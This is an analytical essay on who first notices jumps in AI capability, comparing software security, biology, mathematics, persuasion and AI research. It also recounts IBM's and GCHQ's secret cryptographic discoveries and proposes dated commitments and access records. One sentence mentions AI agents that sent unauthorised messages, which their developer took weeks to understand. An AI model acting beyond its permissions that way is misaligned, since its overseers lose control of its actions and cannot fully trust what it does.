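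GPT-OSS-120b had been free to download for eight months when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anyone could have shown it that OpenBSD function, but they would have needed to know which function to choose. This is the main objection to treating the test as a match for Mythos Preview's discoveries. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the models received hints about both where to look and what to look for. Fort acknowledges this and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an unaided search.

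Chase Brower, a reader of Fort's post, gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran seven models on both versions, most of them three times each. They reported a flaw in all 20 recorded runs on the original code, but also in 13 of 19 on the repaired code, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time.

A model that flags all code as flawed will always flag the function with the real flaw when someone points to it. If these models raised false alarms on ordinary code as often as on the repaired function, a search of 1,000 functions containing one flaw would produce nearly 700 reports. The rate on ordinary code is probably lower, since the repaired function closely resembles the flawed one. Even so, someone would have to sort through the reports, as Heelan did with o3.

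Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested whether models could find the flaws themselves. It reports that three leading models and two open-source ones missed two of the flaws Anthropic had described unless the prompts contained extremely revealing hints. It argues that finding a flaw is far harder than checking one that somebody else has found. Semgrep and AISLE both sell security products, so both have a stake in the results.

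Fort replies that a good system narrows the search before giving the model a difficult question. Anthropic's procedure ranks files by how exposed they are to attack, so Mythos Preview had some help too. AISLE says it has used a range of models since mid-2025 to find more than 180 flaws that others have confirmed. That record is better evidence for Fort's argument than the April test, though it includes work by larger models and depends on AISLE's expertise.

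There was probably a capability overhang in finding flaws before Anthropic's announcement, and AISLE had already noticed part of it. The test is much weaker evidence that outsiders could have noticed the jump in exploit writing. When Fort asked the models how they would get around a limit on the size of the FreeBSD exploit, none arrived at Mythos Preview's solution. Several suggested alternatives, but nobody ran them. Fort writes that this kind of creative step is where "Mythos-class capability genuinely separates", although he expects giving the smaller models tools would narrow the gap.

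## How the answer changes from one domain to another

Most of the evidence so far comes from software security, where an outsider with a laptop can find a flaw and prove that it is real. Few other fields work that way. Who notices a capability jump first depends largely on four features of the domain:

- how cheaply people can check a result
- how rare the expertise is that they need to recognise it
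- whether people outside the developer may lawfully run the test
- whether success leaves traces that others can see

If checking is easy and many people have the expertise, somebody will probably soon notice what a released model can do. Legal limits reduce the number of people who are allowed to check. People who have never had access to the model can still notice a jump if it leaves visible traces, as the Linux maintainers did when the bug reports they received improved.

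### Software security

In software security, a crash proves a flaw, and anyone who has the program can confirm it by running the same input. A computer can repeat the check thousands of times. It is generally legal to examine software on your own machine, although breaking into somebody else's is a crime almost everywhere. Finding or exploiting a flaw also leaves traces in bug reports, repairs and intrusion logs.

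Expertise is the scarce resource in this domain. Heelan needed his knowledge of the Linux kernel to pick out one correct report from about fifty false ones. But thousands of people have comparable skills, and they work for developers, universities, software projects and criminal gangs. This is why many different actors have been the first to notice something, and why who came first often depended on who had access to the model.

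### Biology and chemistry

A model can describe how to carry out an experiment, but testing whether the description works takes weeks in a laboratory, with equipment and trained staff. Laws restrict who may hold dangerous pathogens and toxic chemicals, and nobody may build a weapon to test a model's advice. If an attacker did succeed with a model's help, there might be no trace until people fell ill.

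Testers therefore rely on substitutes, mostly written questions. The best known set is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in April 2025. Its questions are about why a laboratory procedure has gone wrong and how to fix it, the kind of knowledge that virologists learn in the lab and seldom write down. The questions leave out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses part of the test. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts.

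Götting and colleagues, who worked outside OpenAI, published within a week of o3's release, but they probably weren't the first to notice the jump. OpenAI had already tested its own models on a set of virology questions from SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the test. In February 2025 it warned that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Ordinary users were unlikely to notice, because someone who asks a model why an experiment failed can't tell a good answer from a plausible one without testing it in the lab.

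Written tests also measure progress imprecisely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* excludes the 172 of 279 questions that need images, leaving 107, on which experts scored 21.1%. A model that scored 40% on 107 questions would have a margin of error of about nine points either way, so a modest improvement from one release to the next would be hard to detect.

#### A trial in a real laboratory

A high score on a virology test doesn't mean a model can help a beginner do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) points out that benchmarks can't measure hands-on skill or show whether a novice can get expert-level help from a model. The second gap is a problem of elicitation, since a beginner may not know which question a virologist would ask next.

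The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models from mid-2025. They registered their plan in advance and had independent judges assess the results. The two groups were about equal in size. Four people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the group without it (6.6%).

This is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It is much weaker evidence about smaller effects, because so few people in either group finished. If AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have missed the difference about seven times in ten.

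The trial was also slow. By the time it appeared in February 2026, developers had released several stronger models, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have followed. Laboratory trials can correct false impressions from test scores, but they are poor at giving early notice of a jump.

#### Decisions made on suspicion

Developers have had to act before such evidence existed. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any earlier model. The company had not established that the model crossed its threshold for helping people make biological or chemical weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. It treated the product as having High capability in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help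 a novice cause severe harm.

Both companies suspected a jump, as OpenAI later did with Astra, but neither had yet noticed one in the strict sense. The trial, held around the same time, neither confirmed their suspicion nor proved them wrong. They were worried about rare successes as well as typical ones, and a trial of 153 people can't measure the rare ones.

In biology, the public evidence suggests that developers are the first to suspect a jump in capability, but nobody has yet shown that one has occurred. Government laboratories may know more, because they can lawfully run experiments that companies can't, and they have good reason to keep the results secret.

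### Mathematics

A published mathematical proof contains everything others need to check it, so nobody needs a permit or a laboratory. Checking can still take a lot of expert work. First Proof is a project that sets AI systems unpublished research problems. In its second round, thirty expert referees reviewed 39 proofs written in ordinary language, with two or three referees for each proof (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*).

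Checking a proof takes people far less work when somebody writes it in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, because a small program called the kernel confirms every step. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what it should, but they no longer have to follow the argument.

#### Users with a list of problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved questions. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on a website with a discussion page for each. In late 2025, people began giving these problems to AI systems that anyone could use. One of them, the mathematician Boris Alexeev, gave problem 124 to Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the company Harmonic. Aristotle proved a version of the problem that turned out to be easier than the one Erdős probably intended.

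A few weeks later, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro together with Aristotle to get a complete Lean proof for Problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls this the first recognised case of an AI system solving an Erdős problem on its own. The forum's users did the rest of the checking. Some thought at first that a person had supplied a key observation, until the mathematician Terence Tao vouched that nobody had. KoishiChan, a participant who had often found old solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched the literature and found none.

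Users noticed this ability early because they had a ready-made list of questions and a quick way to check the answers. AI Dungeon's players had neither when they found that GPT-3 reasoned better when it worked step by step. But the early Erdős results were mostly modest. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, says that mathematicians generally regard the problems involved as relatively easy, and that some had already been solved in the literature.

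People also did much of the work. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) sorts the recorded uses of AI on Erdős problems by type. It lists at least 116 collaborations with significant human involvement and at least 77 literature searches. Each of these types was more common than AI working alone.

#### Developers take the lead

The first major result came from a developer. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says OpenAI found the disproof while evaluating the model, and that the company tests its models on open problems during development. Nine mathematicians then verified and explained the argument. Days later, according to Liu, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos had independently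 found a slightly weaker disproof. Two companies had the ability at about the same time, and outsiders could not have tried either model on the problem without permission.

Some important results needed only a publicly available model. On 19 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939. He had found it with Claude Fable 5, which had returned to public sale on 1 July. The conjecture says, roughly, that if a set of polynomial formulas passes a certain test everywhere, then the outputs always determine the inputs. Alpöge's formulas pass the test but give the same output for different inputs.

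A computer can check both facts quickly. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) is an independent check dated 20 July. Alpöge worked for the developer but used a model available to any customer. The discovery therefore depended more on asking the right question than on early access, and the announcement credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting it.

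Other released models had abilities that nobody had drawn out. On 1 August, OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems by its then unreleased Astra model. One solution proved the existence of non-sofic groups, a kind of algebraic structure that mathematicians had long looked for. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that two released models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable, then proved the same result in their ordinary chat windows. Any user might have obtained the proof before OpenAI published it, though knowing that a problem has a solution helps a great deal, and a model with web access might have seen OpenAI's.

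Outsiders also got better results from released models by using their own tools. Liu describes Rethlas, an open-source program in which one copy of a model writes a proof and another checks it for mistakes. GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof for one algebra problem, while Rethlas, running on GPT-5.5, produced a correct one in 44 minutes. Liu works on these tools and chose the examples, so they show that such improvements are possible but not how often they occur.

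| Result | Model | Who noticed | How others checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem 728, January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, open to outsiders | A user | Lean proof, then a literature search by forum users |
| Unit-distance conjecture, May 2026 | Unreleased OpenAI model | OpenAI | Nine mathematicians |
| Jacobian conjecture, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, on public sale | An Anthropic employee | Independent computer checks within about a day |
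| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Claude | The same employee | Lean and outside checkers, a day after the announcement |

The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge told the Associated Press he found the proof late on 15 November and asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he could announce it, because the company was about to make its stock market debut.

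He published about 17 million lines of Lean code on 20 November. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled it and several independent programs had accepted the proof. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. The developer was five days ahead of the public, and outsiders needed only one more day to confirm a proof that no human could read in full.

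#### Epoch AI's test

Individual announcements can't show when a model gained an ability. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". They add that unless someone tests several models on the same problems, nobody can tell when AI first became able to solve them.

FrontierMath Erdős is a set of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose them because a solution to any one would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, $300 and 72 hours of working time, and had to write its proof or disproof in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Fable solved none.

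Astra's lead of two conjectures to none is small, but luck doesn't explain it. Counting later attempts, Astra solved one conjecture in all six tries and the other in all four. The other models had only one try at each, so they might have succeeded with more. Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets, which raised its total to five. One of the extra three was a question Erdős asked in 1931. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

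Epoch AI had early access to Astra but wasn't the first to notice the jump. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is dated 1 September, a month after OpenAI published its ten results. The test did give outsiders a fixed measure that OpenAI had not chosen. By 29 October, people had solved 17 of the test's 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Bloom estimates that AI had solved only three to five problems of that standard before August.

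#### The 722 manuscripts

Many of those 17 solutions came from a single release. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an internal model that outsiders could not use. They covered 372 groups of related results from about 4,000 attempted problems, so roughly one problem in eleven produced something OpenAI thought worth publishing.

About half of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released were unverified at the time, according to Liu. Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that the company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. The error ruined an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised fourteen manuscripts within days. Liu reports that OSVerify, an AI checking tool from his group, found mistakes in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, although he doesn't claim that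 all the mistakes were fatal.

By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. If each group has one main result, 42% is about 156 results. Even if every unchecked proof failed, the checked results would be far beyond anything AI had done in mathematics a year earlier.

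In mathematics, a developer can therefore give the public strong evidence of what a model can do without releasing it, as OpenAI did. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it had to withhold most of its evidence to avoid helping attackers.

A correct proof is weaker evidence of how the model found it. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to a single AI agent, but it did not publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem. Sutherland says in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can run the model themselves. It can also be unclear whether a result was the model's own. In September, two mathematicians accused OpenAI of using their unpublished ideas for its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI denied the accusation.

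Easy checking also depends on the developer publishing its proofs. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a result about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, but withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists considered it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports complaints that this secrecy makes needless errors more likely. The group has since released the Lean code, and *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, argues that the code proves much less than OpenAI claimed. For the first week or so, anyone who took the announcement as evidence of a jump had no way to measure it.

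Expertise still matters after a computer has checked a proof. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), written by a mathematician, describes a colleague who found one of his favourite problems among the 722 manuscripts and could not understand the solution. To recognise a jump in mathematics, a person needs to know both that the proof is valid, which a checker can confirm, and that the problem was hard, which only somebody who knows the field can judge.

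### Persuasion

Someone who changes their mind after talking to a chatbot can't know whether a weaker argument would have worked as well. The developer can read the conversation but usually doesn't know what the person believed before it or did afterwards. Millions of people might therefore talk to a more persuasive model without any of them noticing that it was unusual.

Researchers can notice a model's effect on people's opinions only by comparing groups. Suppose a model moves opinions six points further than a human does on a 100-point scale, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points. An experiment would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. To have the same chance of detecting a two-point gap between one model and its successor, it would need nearly 1,600 in each.

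The largest claim so far comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June 2026 study by researchers at AISI and the University of Oxford. It reports four comparisons. In two of them, AI changed people's attitudes more than laypeople and elite competitive debaters did.

For the third comparison, the researchers recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. Half of them had tried to persuade strangers in about 10,000 conversations or more. The canvassers moved attitudes by 6.9 percentage points and AI moved them by about 12.8, a difference of 5.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5).

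In the fourth comparison, people talked to AI or to a canvasser and could then give real money to charity. AI was nearly three times as effective at raising donations. This result is harder to dismiss than a change on a questionnaire, because people are less likely to give money out of politeness than to say they agree.

All the conversations took place in writing, which kept the canvassers from using some of the skills they normally rely on when talking to people, such as tone of voice and a friendly manner. The 19 canvassers also came from a single firm. The study is strong evidence that AI can beat experienced people at written persuasion, but it doesn't show which would be more persuasive in person.

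It is weaker evidence of a jump because it compares AI with people, not with a series of earlier models. Anthropic had published an experiment in April 2024 in which arguments by Claude 3 Opus were about as persuasive as arguments written by people, but the two designs differ too much for their results to show a trend. The earlier experiment does show that developers can test for this ability too, and they may have unpublished results.

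Outside researchers face few legal obstacles here. They need willing participants, ethical approval and access to a model, and a university can arrange all three. The main difficulty is recruiting enough people, so early access gives developers less of an advantage than it does in software security, and academic and government researchers have supplied much of the public evidence. But these researchers notice a new ability only when they happen to run an experiment, which may be long after it appeared.

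### AI research itself

A jump in AI's ability to speed up AI research could matter more than a jump in any other domain, because it would make later jumps come sooner. It is also the hardest for outsiders to see, because the work takes place inside a few companies, on private code, and they keep the most useful results secret from their competitors.

Public tests cover only parts of AI development. In one, a model has to reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the test fifteen months later. But it also says that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside AI companies.

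In September 2026, Anthropic published some of this evidence as an index. It estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning Claude takes charge of the work while people supervise. The share was under 1% in February and 26% in August. If the figures are right, Anthropic's staff saw a large change over six months that most of the public heard about only at the end.

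Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the count, because that would require the company's records of who did what. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. Other people might draw the line between leading a piece of work and helping with it differently, and the total depends on how much weight each piece gets. If people led 74 of a company's projects and Claude led the other 26, Claude would lead 26% of the projects, but only about 3% of the work if each of its projects were a tenth the size of the others.

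Like all-or-nothing scoring, the index could also make gradual progress look sudden, because a project may count only once Claude can lead all of it. Anthropic's incentives don't help in judging the figure, because a high one impresses customers and investors but also suggests that the company is nearing the threshold in its own safety policy.

Some evidence is public. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude Code accounts for 4.5% of all public changes to software on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, or about 2.6 million a week. Anyone can count these changes, and a sudden rise would show that more people were using the tool, but not whether AI research was going faster. The article also says that human review of code has become the constraint inside Anthropic.

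METR's investigation in the autumn came closest to an outside check. METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving and found that the pace had roughly doubled. That makes a large rise in Claude's role more believable, but it can't confirm the 26%, which measures something different.

### The domains compared

The best case in each row is the best-documented example of the usual first noticer spotting a jump. The last column shows how strong the public evidence is that this actor noticed first and that the jump was real.

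| Domain | Usual first noticer | Best case | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software security | The developer for unreleased models, researchers and users for released ones | Anthropic and Mythos Preview's exploit writing | Strong, because outside tests later confirmed the jump |
| Biology and chemistry | The developer, on suspicion | Anthropic's and OpenAI's precautionary decisions in 2025 | Weak, because the laboratory trial found no clear benefit but was small and used older models |
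| Mathematics | Users for the early, easier problems, and developers for most major results since May 2026 | OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture | Strong on the results that others have checked, moderate on who was first |
| Persuasion | Academic and government researchers | The June 2026 study by AISI and Oxford researchers | Strong on written persuasion, weak on when the ability appeared and who first knew |
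| AI research | The developer | Anthropic's index of the work that Claude leads | Strong that insiders see it first, weak on the size of the jump |

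## Whether the public record shows who was really first

Outsiders can count only the discoveries that somebody announced or failed to keep secret, and these are not a fair sample. Developers and academics gain from announcing a capability jump. Quanta Magazine (2026), for example, describes AI results on Erdős's mathematics problems as "a series of PR coups" for the world's largest technology companies. Attackers, however, gain from hiding a jump, and intelligence officers may be breaking the law if they reveal one.

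Invented numbers can illustrate how far this could distort the record. Suppose there are 100 jumps, and one of three groups notices each jump first.

| Who noticed first | Jumps | Share that becomes public | Jumps on the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 40 | 80% | 32 |
| Outside researchers | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| Attackers and agencies | 40 | 5% | 2 |

Attackers and agencies noticed 40% of the jumps first but account for only 4% of those on the record. The record becomes more distorted if developers and researchers later notice and announce the 38 jumps that attackers and agencies kept quiet about, because developers and researchers will then seem to have been first to notice 88 jumps instead of 50.

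Nobody knows how often each group is really first. The public learned that the NSA had tested Mythos on classified systems largely because Senator Warner repeated what a general had told him. In two well-documented cases from cryptography, groups working in secret were years ahead of the people who got the credit.

### Two secret discoveries in cryptography

In the early 1970s IBM designed a cipher after a bank asked it to protect the messages sent by cash machines. The NSA gave technical advice, and in 1977 the US government adopted the cipher as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The full method was public, but the reasons for its design were not, so many people suspected a deliberate weakness.

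IBM was in fact hiding its knowledge of a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target to encrypt two messages that differ in a known way, then studies how the encrypted versions differ. DES combines each piece of a message with a piece of the secret key using an operation called exclusive or (⊕), which compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. If message pieces *a* and *b* meet the same piece of key, *k*, then

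(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

The key cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference without knowing the key. DES then puts the bits through lookup tables, which turn some input differences into certain output differences unusually often. In one table, an input difference leads to the same output difference in 8 of the 32 possible pairs, when an even spread over the 16 possible output differences would give 2. An attacker with enough pairs of messages can work out the key by following the most likely differences through the cipher's 16 rounds.

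Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* presented differential cryptanalysis around 1990 as "a new type of cryptanalytic attack". The attack could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer, but it was impractical against the full cipher because it needed over 100 trillion chosen messages.

Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explained why DES held up so well against differential cryptanalysis. He had been on the IBM team, which knew about the attack as early as 1974. The team called it the "T attack" and designed the lookup tables in DES to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept quiet because publishing the design rules would have revealed the attack and weakened America's lead in cryptography.

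Coppersmith had a personal interest in defending DES, but the lookup tables support his account. They resist the attack far better than random tables would, and they had been public since the 1970s, so IBM could not have altered them to fit his story.

Even so, it is hard to say who was first. Coppersmith dates IBM's knowledge but not the NSA's, so the agency may have known earlier. Among academics, he credits Sean Murphy with publishing the method first, in 1990, though Biham and Shamir had been working on it since 1988. The textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* reports that Shamir later challenged Coppersmith to say that he had found no stronger attack on DES since, and that Coppersmith did not answer.

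The other case involves GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the recipient can decrypt it. James Ellis of GCHQ worked out in 1970 that this was possible, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman independently found essentially the same method in 1977. They got the credit for two decades, until GCHQ disclosed its work in 1997.

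These cases show that a secret discovery can stay out of the public record for 20 years or more, and that researchers can honestly believe they were first. The cases can't show how often this happens, because people know of them only through later disclosures.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. GCHQ's mathematicians did their own research and needed nobody's permission. But companies build today's leading AI models, so an agency must get access to a model before it can find a new ability in it. The NSA, for example, tested Mythos Preview through Anthropic's programme.

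IBM's silence is a closer match, since the company knew something important and agreed with a government not to publish it. An AI developer could do the same, but its secret would probably not last 16 years, because somebody else is likely to find the ability once rivals have a similar model. OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the same Erdős conjecture within days of each other, and open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by months on hacking tests.

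An agency is more likely to gain a lasting lead if its secret is a method of elicitation. If it developed that method by training an open-weight model on classified material, it would be doing its own research, as GCHQ did.

### Discoveries that were not real

Some announced discoveries turn out to be mistakes. In October 2025, several people posted on social media about GPT-5's work on Erdős's problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that it had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. *Erdosgate*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, reports that 100,000 people viewed an earlier post by OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck.

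The Decoder reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, objected right away. On his site, "open" means he personally does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers that he had missed. The OpenAI researchers admitted the mistake, and most of the original posts disappeared.

GPT-5 had still shown a useful skill by finding papers that the person who keeps the list didn't know about. The correction was also a poor guide to later progress, because within about three months a user had obtained a genuine solution to Problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle.

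An earlier mistake involved Google. On 16 April 2023, the American television programme *60 Minutes* reported that one of its models had learned Bengali by itself. The presenter, Scott Pelley, said the model had not been trained to know the language, according to BuzzFeed News. James Manyika, a Google executive, said that after very little prompting the model could translate "all of Bengali".

Margaret Mitchell (2023), who formerly co-led Google's AI ethics team, corrected the claim the next day. The model was PaLM, and Google's data sheet listed Bengali as 0.026% of its training data, a figure TweakTown repeats. Google trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens, so about 200 million of them were in Bengali.

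Mitchell wrote that the claim "appears to be a lie", but the false part, that the model had never seen Bengali, came from Pelley and is not in Manyika's quoted words. Google may still have been surprised by how little prompting the model needed. The linguist Emily Bender raised a different objection, asking how anyone could test whether a model translates "all of Bengali" (AIwire, 2023).

Both corrections came quickly because the critics had something public to check. Bloom could explain his own website, and Mitchell could read Google's data sheet. Developers now seldom publish such a detailed breakdown of their training data, so a similar mistake about a 2026 model might go uncorrected for much longer. Other mistakes may still be in the public record because nobody outside the company can check them.

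### Whether Mythos Preview was a jump

People can also accept a model's test results and still disagree about whether they amount to a jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of them measuring exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

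Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding software flaws. In May 2026, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 major organisations was 262% above its 2025 level. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so the organisations may simply have searched much harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a program that other AI tools had already examined.

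In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus accepted that the model was much better at coding than its predecessors. But he argued, relying on a graph by Ramez Naam, that it was "not actually far off trend" on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general ability.

That graph was weaker evidence than an official score. Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI had not published one for Mythos Preview. Outsiders had converted Anthropic's internal results to Epoch AI's scale and got about 161, which was probably slightly too high. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* adds that Naam had used Claude for the conversion, and that his graph gave an older model a different score from its public one.

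Anthropic's own version of the index, which includes internal tests, appeared to show a jump. The company estimated that its models' progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.28, depending on which earlier model it used as the turning point.

The two conclusions differ partly because they compare Mythos Preview with different models. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its general index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Starting from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025, that trend would reach about 159 by the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A score of 161 would put the model only a month or two ahead of the industry. But Anthropic's previous leading model, Opus 4.6, had scored 155 in February. At the trend rate, a gain of six points would take about five months, and Anthropic made it in two. Part of what looked like a jump may have been Anthropic catching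 up with OpenAI.

A general index can also hide a large gain in one skill. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field. In a simple average of 37 tests, a 40-point gain on one test would raise the average by about one point. Epoch AI's calculation is more complicated, but it also combines many kinds of ability.

Marcus was therefore probably right about general ability, and Anthropic was right about exploit writing. Claude Fable 5, a later model in the same family, was released in June. Epoch AI scored it at 162.5, within a point of the same trend, which gives Marcus's view some support. The improvement in exploit writing is no smaller as a result, because it is measured against earlier models' exploits.

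Epoch AI also found that people had confused two versions of Mythos Preview. An early version was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while the one that partners received in April was much stronger. This makes it harder to calculate how long Anthropic took to notice the jump. Its staff began using an early version on 24 February, and if that version lacked the full ability, counting from that date would overstate the delay.

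### Evidence that would date a discovery better

Anthropic could probably settle much of this from its internal test logs, which should show which version of the model first wrote a working exploit for Firefox, and on what day. But a log can prove only that the evidence existed, and developers may not understand such evidence right away. OpenAI, for example, took weeks to understand its agents' unauthorised messages. To establish when Anthropic noticed, a historian would also need the messages or meeting notes in which staff discussed the results. Cheng and colleagues write that the model's ability to combine partial exploits into complete attacks concerned them most in internal testing, but they don't say when they became concerned.

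Dated commitments would let outsiders check such a claim without relying on the company's memory. The hashes that Carlini and colleagues published on 7 April can prove only that Anthropic had certain documents by then. If Anthropic had published a hash of its test results weekly from February, it could later have shown when the results changed, without revealing any flaws in the meantime.

A developer could abuse such a system by committing to one document that reports a jump and another that reports none, then revealing whichever suited it. To prevent this, the rules would have to require developers to reveal every document after a fixed period. Outside researchers could use the same method when they need to delay publication to protect a software maintainer or finish an experiment.

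Access records showing when each employee, partner, evaluator and agency first used each version would reveal who had an opportunity to notice a jump, and would rule out some claims to have been first. They could also give the date the NSA started using Mythos Preview, which the public statement puts only at "by April". For a model on public sale, the developer could search stored requests for the earliest sign of an ability, if it had kept them and customers' privacy rights allowed it. A company could still leave out inconvenient entries, so an outside auditor would need to copy the records as they were made.

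None of these records would cover someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer. If that person finds a new ability and keeps it secret, the public may have to wait for a voluntary account like Coppersmith's, which came 20 years late.
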